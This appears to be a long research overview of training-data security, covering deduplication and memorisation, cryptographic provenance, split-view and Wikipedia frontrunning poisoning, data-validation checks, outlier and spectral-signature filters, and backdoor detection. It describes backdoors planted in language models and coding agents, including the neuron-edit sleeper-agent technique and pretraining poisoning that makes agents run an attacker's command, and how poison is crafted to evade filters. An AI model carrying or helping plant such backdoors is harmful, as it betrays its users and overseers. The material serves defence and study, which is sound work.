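Many web datasets already remove exact duplicate pages, but quotations, advertisements and templates still recur across different pages. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found a 61-word sentence about wedding decorations that appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text that had already gone through some deduplication.

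Lee and colleagues remove exact repeats by joining the whole dataset into one long string and sorting all its suffixes, the pieces that run from some position to the end. The sorted suffixes of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Two neighbours in this list start with the repeated string "ana", so the software can find repeats by comparing each suffix with the next. If two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the software removes that run from one of them.

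Lee and colleagues find documents that are similar but not identical by comparing the sets of five-token runs in each. If two documents each have 100 distinct runs and share 90 of them, they have 110 between them, so the overlap is 90/110, or 0.82. Checking every pair in a large dataset would take too long, so the software uses short numerical signatures to select likely matches, then checks those more carefully. With the researchers' settings, it selects about 99.5% of pairs with an overlap of 0.8, about 30% of pairs with an overlap of 0.7, and almost none with an overlap of 0.5.

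"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4 before and after deduplication, using 100,000 texts generated by each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. Removing near-copies lowered this to 0.19%, and removing exact repeats lowered it to 0.14%. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as the model trained on the original data, and the smaller datasets took less computation to train on.

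Kandpal and colleagues tested two of the same models and found that the one trained on deduplicated data produced about a twentieth as much copied text. Two of their three membership attacks were also weaker against that model, but the third, which compares the model with a reference model, worked almost as well.

In private training, deduplication can reduce seven copies to one and restore ε = 2 for the text they share. This works only if deduplication happens after documents are sampled, because sampling itself created copies in VaultGemma's case. Deduplication can also leak information, since whether one record is kept may depend on another.

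### Near-copies

Later results were less encouraging. Carlini and colleagues tested the models from Lee and colleagues' study on passages repeated in the original C4. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, deduplication reduced the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It stopped helping beyond about 100 copies, probably because the software had missed some versions of the most common passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that deduplicating the training data only slightly reduced the total amount of text extractable from the Pythia models.

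Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much near-copies contribute. They planted artificial passages of 100 tokens in books and fine-tuned a language model on them. They scored membership inference on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| What the training data contained | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
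| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |

If the four changes are spread evenly through the passage, two versions rarely share 50 consecutive tokens, so a filter that removes exact repeats of that length would leave them in. Near-copies also occur naturally. Almost 30% of the repeated passages that Shilov and colleagues examined in the Pile had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed.

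An attacker could exploit the same weakness to plant a text in a form that a search for copies would not find. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on hundreds of damaged versions of a text, each with some tokens replaced by random ones. Even when they replaced every second token, a model with only half a billion parameters learned to produce the original word for word.

### Repeated secrets in private fine-tuning

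*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* avoids the uncertainty in the VaultGemma test because the researchers knew exactly how often each secret occurred. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the data, each between one and 50 times, and fine-tuned four models on it. They then gave each model the text before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the output.

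Without differential privacy, extraction rose steeply with the number of copies of each secret. Llama 3.2 1B leaked 16% of the secrets that occurred five times, 64% at ten times and 95% at twenty. Gemma 3 1B leaked hardly any at ten copies but 62% at fifty.

DP-SGD at ε = 5 stopped all 9,600 attempts to extract a secret, and ten further attempts at each secret, using random sampling, also failed. The formal guarantee cannot explain this, because for a secret repeated fifty times, ε rises from 5 to 250, which is too large to limit anything. As with poisoning, the protection was much stronger in practice than the guarantee implies. However, the private models also did worse at their ordinary tasks, so some of the protection may have come from learning less overall. The researchers warn that stronger attacks could still succeed.

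VaultGemma, one of the four models, output 46% of the secrets that occurred fifty times when the researchers fine-tuned it without differential privacy. Its differential privacy guarantee covers only the data Google used for pretraining, so a company that later adds customer records needs to protect them separately.

### Facts spread over many records

Removing copies does not help when many records give the same information in different words. In its announcement of VaultGemma, Google explains that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide a fact if many sequences contain information about it. This is intended, since a model that could not provide any widely reported fact would be of little use.

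How many records must contain a fact before a model learns it depends on the training run. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 for 15 passes through data containing invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them. These thresholds come from a small experiment and do not carry over to VaultGemma, whose batches average half a million sequences.

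Ramesh and colleagues also had VaultGemma write articles about AI products and related topics, most of them too recent to be in GPT-2's training data. An automated checker found support in the corresponding Wikipedia articles for 43% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 28% for GPT-2 XL. On science topics, both models scored about 39%. VaultGemma therefore probably learned some recent facts from its training data, though far from all of them.

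Differentially private training treats a private fact that several people wrote about the same way as a widely reported one. Suppose twenty employees each mention a colleague's illness in an email, and their company trains a model on those emails with ε = 2 per email. Deduplication would not remove any of them, because the wording differs. By group privacy, the guarantee for the twenty emails together weakens to ε = 40. Choosing the user as the privacy unit does not help, because each email has a different author. The ε = 2 guarantee would cover the illness only if the company treated all twenty emails as one unit, which would require knowing beforehand which emails mention it.

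## How can a developer show that data has not been altered?

Differentially private training works on whatever dataset the developer supplies. If somebody swaps a thousand pictures after a publisher checks them but before a developer trains on them, DP-SGD limits the effect of each swapped picture but does not reveal the swap. Cryptographic checks can reveal it, provided that somebody vouched for the correct pictures beforehand.

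### From publisher to training run

Suppose a botanical garden publishes 20,000 labelled photographs of plants. Once the curators have checked the collection, they compute a cryptographic hash of every file, which is a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but even a small change to the file gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with a given hash. Trying files at random would take around 2^256 attempts, a 78-digit number.

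The curators list each photograph's name, label and hash in a manifest, then hash the manifest. If someone replaces a photograph, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. Editing the manifest, whether to change a label or to match a new photograph, changes the manifest's hash. A developer who has the correct 64-character manifest hash can therefore check the entire download by recomputing the hashes.

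Developers can use ordinary tools to show that data has not been altered. PyTorch's *HashChecker*, a step in a data-loading library, checks each file's hash against a list of expected hashes and raises an error if one differs. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, names large files in its storage system by their SHA-256 hashes, as a staff member told jwkirchenbauer in *File checksums*.

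A hash is only as trustworthy as its source. NIST's *SHA-256 hash file for nominal 3.5 mL injection scan 2*, a separate file that accompanies a set of CT scans, lets a user detect a damaged download. But an intruder who controls a publisher's web server can replace the data, the manifest and the hash together.

To guard against this, the garden can add a digital signature. Its software generates two linked keys, a private one that the garden keeps secret and a public one that it distributes. The software uses the private key and the manifest's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the manifest. An intruder on the web server who lacks the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a substitute manifest. The developer needs the garden's real public key and should get it from somewhere other than that server.

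The garden could still sign two manifests and send a poisoned one to a single customer. A public append-only log can reveal this. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. If the garden enters each manifest's hash in the log, a customer can check whether they received the same version as everyone else. This works only if outsiders compare what they see, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show them to different people.

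After the download, the developer shrinks the photographs to a standard size, which gives every file new bytes and a new hash. The garden's hashes no longer match the files, so the developer has to extend the record with each file's old hash, the operation and the new hash. Whoever ran the operation signs the entry. Just before training, the software recomputes the hashes. A mismatch means that a disk failed, or that an employee or intruder changed a file after its approval.

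### What a valid hash leaves open

A valid hash proves that data has not changed since somebody vouched for it, but it does not rule out earlier tampering. If a volunteer gave the garden a hundred subtly altered photographs and the curators missed the alterations, all hundred would have valid hashes, a genuine signature and an entry in the log.

A signature also shows only which key was used, not who used it. Stolen passwords create the same problem for software publishers. *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers put malware into the company's code repositories after somebody failed to change compromised credentials. Anyone who checked only that the code came from Microsoft's account would have accepted the malware.

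If the garden later learns that the volunteer was malicious, it can still use the record to identify which hundred photographs to remove, and developers can work out which of their models were trained on them.

### Buying the pictures behind a list

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, and each user downloads the pictures separately. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses. The owner of a website can replace the picture at a listed address at any time without any change to the list.

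Domains can also change owners, because they are leased and anyone can take one over when the holder stops paying. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different content at the same address. They looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, from two data centres each time, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then calculated how many pictures an attacker with $1,000 could control by buying the domains with the most pictures per dollar. The table gives some of their figures. The numbers of pictures are calculated from the shares, which are minimums.

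| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

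Older datasets tend to have decayed further, so an attacker can buy a larger share of them for the same money. The same money buys far more pictures in newer, larger datasets, which matters more if an attack depends on the number of poisoned records. For $60 a year, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. Even new datasets are exposed, as with COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to collect. An attacker could have bought 0.1% of it for under $1,000 on the day it was released.

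The attacker cannot change the captions, but can replace pictures whose captions already suit the attack. To make a model label an unrelated picture as an apple, Carlini and colleagues found 1,000 pictures on cheap domains with captions that mention apples. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 with the unrelated picture and trained a model that matches pictures to captions. The attack succeeded for 60% of the pictures they tried, with 0.00025% of the dataset poisoned for each. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture as obscene, worked about 90% of the time.

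To find out whether people still download these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they poisoned none because their servers returned only an error message. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions 3M. Its new owner was showing advertisements.

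### Editing just before the snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a training set. But developers train on Wikipedia's official snapshots, which preserve whatever was on each page when it was copied. An attacker can time an edit for that moment, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

An attacker can predict when a snapshot of English Wikipedia will copy a given article. The software makes a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia publishes the start time. If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 14:10, and the next one begins at 00:20, it should reach the same article at about 14:30. An attacker can estimate when the last snapshot reached the article by checking which edits it included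 and which it missed. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour. Roughly 32% of reversed edits had stayed up for more than an hour.

From these figures, the researchers estimate that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into a snapshot. They made no edits themselves. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one.

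If 6.5% of poisoned edits reach a snapshot, an attacker would have to edit about 3,850 articles to get 250 into it, the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. Wikipedia would probably block an account long before that, and editors would notice the gibberish in documents like theirs faster than most vandalism. An attacker with many accounts and plausible text would have a better chance.

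### Why strict checking discards good data

Hashes would stop split-view poisoning completely. The maintainer publishes the hash of each picture next to its address, and the downloading software discards any picture that does not match. However, this check can discard most of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues had the original Conceptual Captions pictures from 2018 and downloaded them again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a strict check would have cut the dataset to a third of its original size.

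Nearly all the changes were probably harmless, since websites routinely compress or resize their pictures. A cryptographic hash cannot distinguish harmless changes from an attack, because any change to a picture produces an unrelated code. With perceptual hashes, which give similar codes to pictures that look alike, a developer could keep the resized pictures. The COYO-700M dataset comes with such hashes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to match one.

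The researchers propose that Wikipedia snapshot its articles in random order over a longer period. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the snapshot is spread over 24 hours, a malicious edit has about a one-in-ten chance of being live when its article is captured. Wikipedia could also hold a finished snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps against an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

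An ordinary web crawl is even harder to verify, because no curator approved an original version. A developer could trust a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. The developer would have to deduplicate the data after this check, because deduplication removes the copies that the check counts.

### What maintainers did

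The reviewers who accepted a paper by Carlini and colleagues for a 2024 security conference objected that its attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. Two small collections of celebrity faces did include hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. LAION had also published hashes, but only of the addresses and captions, so they could not be used to detect a replaced picture.

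After the researchers contacted the maintainers, four LAION datasets and two from the Conceptual Captions family added SHA-256 hashes of their pictures. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the downloader that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the tool can download, resize and package 100 million pictures in 20 hours on one machine. It has to check each picture before resizing it, because a resized picture would no longer match its hash.

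Checking remained optional for LAION-400M because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three more datasets came out without hashes after the first version of the paper. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot problem.

### Government advice

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on protecting training data, *AI Data Security* (2025), jointly with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is advisory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt it.

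The agencies recommend most of the steps in the botanical garden example. Publishers should attach a hash to every raw item and periodically download the material again to look for changes. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision using a signature scheme that a quantum computer could not break. Developers should keep the history of their data in a signed, append-only database, and store a permanently cropped or resized picture as a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, developers should abort the run and audit the data.

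The agencies say that an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists. They concede that filtering data at the scale of a web crawl is "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no method for it.

In the document, the agencies describe differential privacy as a way to protect private information with some loss of accuracy, but they do not list it among their defences against poisoning. Those defences include filtering, anomaly detection, and combining the predictions of several models, which is the idea behind Deep Partition Aggregation.

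They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. This looks like poor advice for backdoors with a rare trigger, given the results Souly and colleagues published later that year.

### Models as part of the supply chain

Most developers do not train a language model from scratch. They download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, and train it further on smaller datasets, often from other people. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft warn that an attacker can poison either the checkpoint or the datasets. They focus on coding agents, models that write software and can run commands, and say that such poisoning can lead to the attacker's code running on the user's computer.

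Scanning a checkpoint for malicious software does not rule out a backdoor. Microsoft explains in an earlier post that a file can carry harmful code that runs when someone opens it, but a backdoor is part of what the model has learned, so there is no such code to find.

An attacker may not need training data to put a backdoor in a model. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers did so in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can detect such edits by looking for anomalies in the parameters.

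Hashes suit this case well. An edit to ten neurons may not show up in tests, but it changes the file's hash as much as replacing the whole model would. A developer who has the original maker's signed hash will catch it at once. But many downloads are versions that someone else has trained further. Their parameters legitimately differ from the original's, so the only available hash comes from whoever made the changes.

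The agencies therefore advise asking model providers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate can cover only the poison that the provider has noticed, and it must include the pretraining data. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on partly poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model (four billion parameters) ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger appeared. The backdoor would have been there even if every file in the clean stage had a valid hash and an honest publisher.

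## What do checks on content catch, and what gets past them?

A valid hash and signature show that a file is the one its publisher approved. Judging whether the publisher should have approved it requires checking the file's contents, and with millions of records, software has to do most of that checking. Some checks look for ordinary faults, such as missing values or garbled text, and others look for records that an attacker planted.

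### Schemas and unit tests

Tables are the easiest data to check, because every column has a definite meaning. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Google built for this. Google uses it to check petabytes of data every day, according to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. The system compares each new batch with a schema, which lists every column, its type, whether it may be empty and which values it may contain. *Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues) explains that the people responsible for the data maintain the schema.

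Amazon's system, Deequ, works in a similar way. In *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) compare its checks to unit tests, the small automatic tests programmers run on their code. Their example is the viewing log of an online video service. The tests require every row to name a customer and a title, every viewing to start before it ends, the priority to be either "hi" or "lo", and the log to contain no more titles than the service offers. Another test trains a small model to predict a customer's country from the postcode and city, and issues a warning if its precision falls below 99%.

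Checks like these catch damage from software faults, such as empty columns, duplicated rows and negative counts. They do not establish that a value is true. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a red product listed as blue, which satisfies the schema because "blue" is a valid colour. A planted photograph of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" would satisfy it for the same reason.

### A drift check with numbers

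Drift is a change in the data from one batch to the next. In the open-source version of Google's system, which TensorFlow (2018), Google's machine-learning software project, introduced on its blog, developers write limits on drift into the schema. Suppose the video service records which device each customer used:

| Device | Yesterday | Today | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 60% | 57% | −3 |
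| Television | 25% | 27.5% | +2.5 |
| Tablet | 15% | 15.5% | +0.5 |

The check takes the largest change in any share, which is 3 points. If the schema allows only 1 point, the software raises an alert, and somebody can find out whether the phone app has stopped logging some sessions or people simply watched more television. The Google team, quoted in Islam's *Building systems to monitor model health in production systems*, prefers this measure because product teams struggle to interpret the usual statistical distances and so cannot set sensible limits. For example, few people would know whether a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.002, the value for the change in the table, is large.

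Deequ can also compare the size of each batch with earlier ones. In the example by Schelter and colleagues, a batch whose size is more than three standard deviations from the mean produces a warning, and more than four produces an error. If the service normally logs 100,000 sessions a day with a standard deviation of 2,000, the warning comes above 106,000 sessions and the error above 108,000.

An attacker who adds 250 records to such a batch triggers neither check, because the extra records increase its size by only an eighth of a standard deviation and change any device's share by at most 0.25 points. An attacker can do more over several days, because the drift check compares each batch only with the one before. Someone who shifts a share by 0.9 points a day can move it 9 points in ten days without triggering an alert, unless the developer also compares new batches with an old one.

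Tighter limits would catch smaller changes but would also produce more false alarms, and people who see too many false alarms stop reading the alerts. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, developed at a large technology company, that was on average 2.1 times as precise as an earlier one. If one in five of the earlier method's alerts were genuine, about two in five of the new method's would be.

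### Filters for web text

Web pages have no columns to check, so text filters rely on cruder signs. A typical pipeline predicts each page's language and discards pages in languages the developer does not want. Rules then remove pages that are very short, are mostly symbols or repeat the same line, and a small classifier may score the rest for quality. Further steps remove or mask personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and delete repeated text.

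Together, these steps can remove most of the content they check, so an attacker has to plant more. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, about 18 planted comments had to reach the filters for each one that entered the training set. But the filters also remove ordinary comments for the same reasons, such as poor style or short length.

None of the steps checks whether a page is true. A well-written article that recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine can pass the checks on language, length and personal details. If the attacker rewords every copy, a search for repeated text finds little. The StarCoder2 filters let Poison Fountain's faulty code through because they don't check whether code is correct.

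### Removing outliers

Filters meant to stop attackers usually assume that a planted record has to be unusual, because one that resembled the honest records would hardly change the model. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies two such filters for models that choose between two classes. Both use the centroid of each class, the average of its records. The sphere filter removes records that are too far from the centroid of their own class. The slab filter measures that distance only along the line joining the two centroids, because that direction separates the classes.

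Steinhardt and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that any planted records could do after passing such a filter. Suppose the attacker adds ε planted records for every clean one (this ε has nothing to do with privacy). Take any fixed model θ, and write L(θ) for its average loss on the clean records and W(θ) for its largest loss on any record that the filter would accept. Then the model that the developer actually trains has an average loss on the clean records of at most

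L(θ) + ε × W(θ)

This follows because training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and planted records together, so the trained model's total is no higher than θ's. Each planted record adds at most W(θ) to θ's total. Because no loss is negative, the trained model's loss on the clean records alone cannot exceed its total.

The bound holds for every θ, so the developer can search for the θ that minimizes it. If some model has an average loss of 0.04 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.1 on anything the filter accepts, adding 30% planted records cannot push the trained model's average loss above 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.07.

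Steinhardt and colleagues extend this to new data by assuming that the training set is large enough for losses on old and new data to be close, and that the filter does not remove clean records the model needs. Training must also find the lowest possible loss, which is realistic for the linear classifiers they used but not for neural networks. Computing the bound requires clean data, so they recommend using the bound to compare filters during design.

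They tested the filters on images of the digits 1 and 7, on photographs of dogs and fish, and on film reviews from IMDB:

| Dataset | Planted records | Centroids calculated from | Error without attack | Error under attack | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30% | clean data | 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | clean data | 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| Film reviews | 3% | clean data | 12% | 23% | |
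| Digits | 30% | poisoned data | 1% | 40% | |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | poisoned data | 1% | 22% | |

The film reviews were much easier to attack than the pictures. They contain 89,527 different words, most of which are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. An attacker can combine these words in many ways without moving a review far from its centroid.

In the last two rows, the developer has no clean data from which to calculate the centroids. Suppose a class's honest records average 0 on some scale and the filter removes anything more than 8 away from the average. A planted record at 10 would fail. But if the attacker adds 30 of these records for every 100 honest ones, the average rises to 2.3, so the planted records are only 7.7 away and pass. With three planted records per 100 honest ones, the average rises to just 0.3 and the filter still works. In the experiments, both image datasets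 also remained safe when planted records made up no more than 5%.

### How 3% of the data broke five filters

A year later, the same three researchers designed attacks specifically to get past filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested the sphere and slab filters and three others:

- A loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the records that it fits worst.
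- A low-rank filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and removes records that lie far outside them.
- A nearest-neighbour filter removes records whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.

Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of every class, and the attacker could add only 3% poisoned data. The attacks still raised the error of a spam detector trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%. An attack counted as successful only if it worked against all five filters, each tested separately.

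One of Koh and colleagues' methods was to put the planted records close together. A check that looks for records without near neighbours could catch a single strange email but miss six similar ones, because they are near each other. Clustering also helps against the loss filter, since a model that learns to fit one of the records fits them all. For the linear classifiers they studied, Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker could use many copies of just two records, one in each class, to produce any model that a varied set of planted records could produce. Removing duplicates would not stop such an attack for long, because the attacker can add a little random variation to every copy.

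Clustering the planted records does not get them past the sphere and slab filters, but the filters' boundaries hardly move when only 3% of the data is planted. An attacker who knows where the boundaries are can search inside them for the most harmful records. To speed up the search, Koh and colleagues first chose a bad model that would still have a low loss on the planted records, then looked for records that would make training produce it.

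The attacker in these experiments had the large advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The planted emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a human reader could have found them odd. Filters also stopped attacks that were not designed to evade them, including all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried.

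### Spectral signatures

Outlier filters can do better if they examine how a neural network represents a record internally. To classify a picture, a network turns it into a list of numbers, layer by layer, and the later layers emphasise whatever helps to determine the label. A backdoor trigger determines the label completely, so training tends to make it stand out. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this in the following way:

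1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the internal representations of all records with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction along which these representations vary most.
4. Score each record by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The method works if the planted records determine the direction of greatest variation. Let ε now be the planted share of the records with one label, and let the gap be the distance between the average planted and average clean representations. The separation between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε) × gap² to the variance along the line between their averages. If the variance within each group is 1, the gap is 8 and ε is 10%, this adds about 5.8, and the line is easy to find. If ε is 1%, it adds only about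 0.6, and ordinary differences between clean pictures may be larger.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates nearly all planted records from nearly all clean ones if the squared gap is at least 6/ε times the variance within each group, where ε is the fraction of records planted. This guarantee requires a gap of at least 7.7 standard deviations when 10% of the records are planted, and 24.5 when 1% are. Small attacks are therefore the hardest to find, but they can still succeed. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack tested on models of computer code succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

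In their own tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 pictures with a small mark and a false label to CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per label. The percentages below are the shares of marked test pictures that the model gave the attacker's label.

| Attacker's label | Planted | Before filtering | Planted pictures left | After filtering | Model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
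| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Other attacks leave no such trace. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) planted 100 pictures with correct-looking labels and no visible trigger. Spectral signatures, a detection method, was given the poisoned class and flagged 135 pictures each time. A random choice of 135 would have included about fifteen planted ones, but the method found none for most pairs of classes and about half of the 100 for one pair.

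### Is it a backdoor or a feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that such failures are unavoidable without assumptions about the data or the attack, which is the theoretical result that NIST cites. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. In another, they left the training data unchanged and showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball".

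As with the cows on grass in the first section, a detector cannot tell from the pictures and labels alone whether an attacker planted the cats in hats or a photographer happened to own them. This limit applies only to a detector that uses nothing except the dataset. Somebody who knows that all the cats in hats came from one new account has a reason to suspect them. A developer also may not need to know where a feature came from. A model that labels any picture containing a tennis ball as a tennis ball is easy to fool whether or not anyone planned it, and adding pictures of other objects next to tennis balls would help in either case.

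Every filter depends on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify how each can fail. Spectral signatures assume that planted records look different inside the network, but an attacker can design records that don't. Some methods assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a large object such as a hat. Others assume that planted records don't improve accuracy on clean data, but those in a carefully made clean-label attack can. Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that a model can do well using only features that appear in many records.

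Researchers based one defense against backdoor attacks on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one record with that feature improves the model's predictions on other records that have it. To estimate this for CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data and calculated how including each record affected the predictions for every other record. Then they searched for groups of records that strongly supported one another and removed the 10% of records that appeared in such groups most often.

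The table shows four of their eight tests. The percentages are accuracy on test pictures with the trigger, so higher means the defence worked better. The third method, by Jin and colleagues, assumes that planted records do not help on clean data.

| Attack | No filter | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% planted | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
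| False labels, 5% planted | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Clean labels, altered pictures, 5% planted | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean labels, trigger only, 10% planted | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature method worked in all eight tests. Jin and colleagues' method did slightly better in six of them, but much worse in the last row. Spectral signatures mostly failed against false labels in these tests, although they had succeeded against false labels in tests by Tran and colleagues.

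In the second row, the strongest-feature method needed different settings. When each model was trained on half the dataset, it already saw so many planted pictures that one more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues avoided this by training on 30% of the data and removing 20% of the records. A developer who did not know how much poison to expect would have to try several settings.

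The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset is also open to question. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a detector ought to find that one first. But an attacker does not need the best trigger. A weaker one that works half the time may be enough, and it would be harder to find. None of the paper's eight tests included an attacker who deliberately weakened the trigger. Training 100,000 small image models is possible, but almost no developer could train even a hundred large language models.

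### Language models as filters

A language model can judge a record's meaning, which rules and word counts cannot. *Phantom Transfer* tested GPT-5.1-mini as a judge of training data. In the basic version, the judge first reads 1,000 records and lists suspicious themes, then removes the records that match them. In the stronger version, it receives a full description of the attack, including its target.

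This worked well against older attacks. The basic judge found every record with the planted trigger word "BadMagick". When given information about the attack, the judge also found every record in a dataset that secretly trains a model to behave like Hitler, with a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. It also found every record in a dataset about Israeli dishes, all of which a comparison of word frequencies missed. In another test, the researchers hid coded messages in 1,035 answers to harmless quiz questions and mixed them with 1,035 ordinary answers. A GPT-5 judge given the code removed all the coded answers and none of the others.

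All of these records contain something that a well-informed reader can point to. Some poisoned records don't.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to that preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

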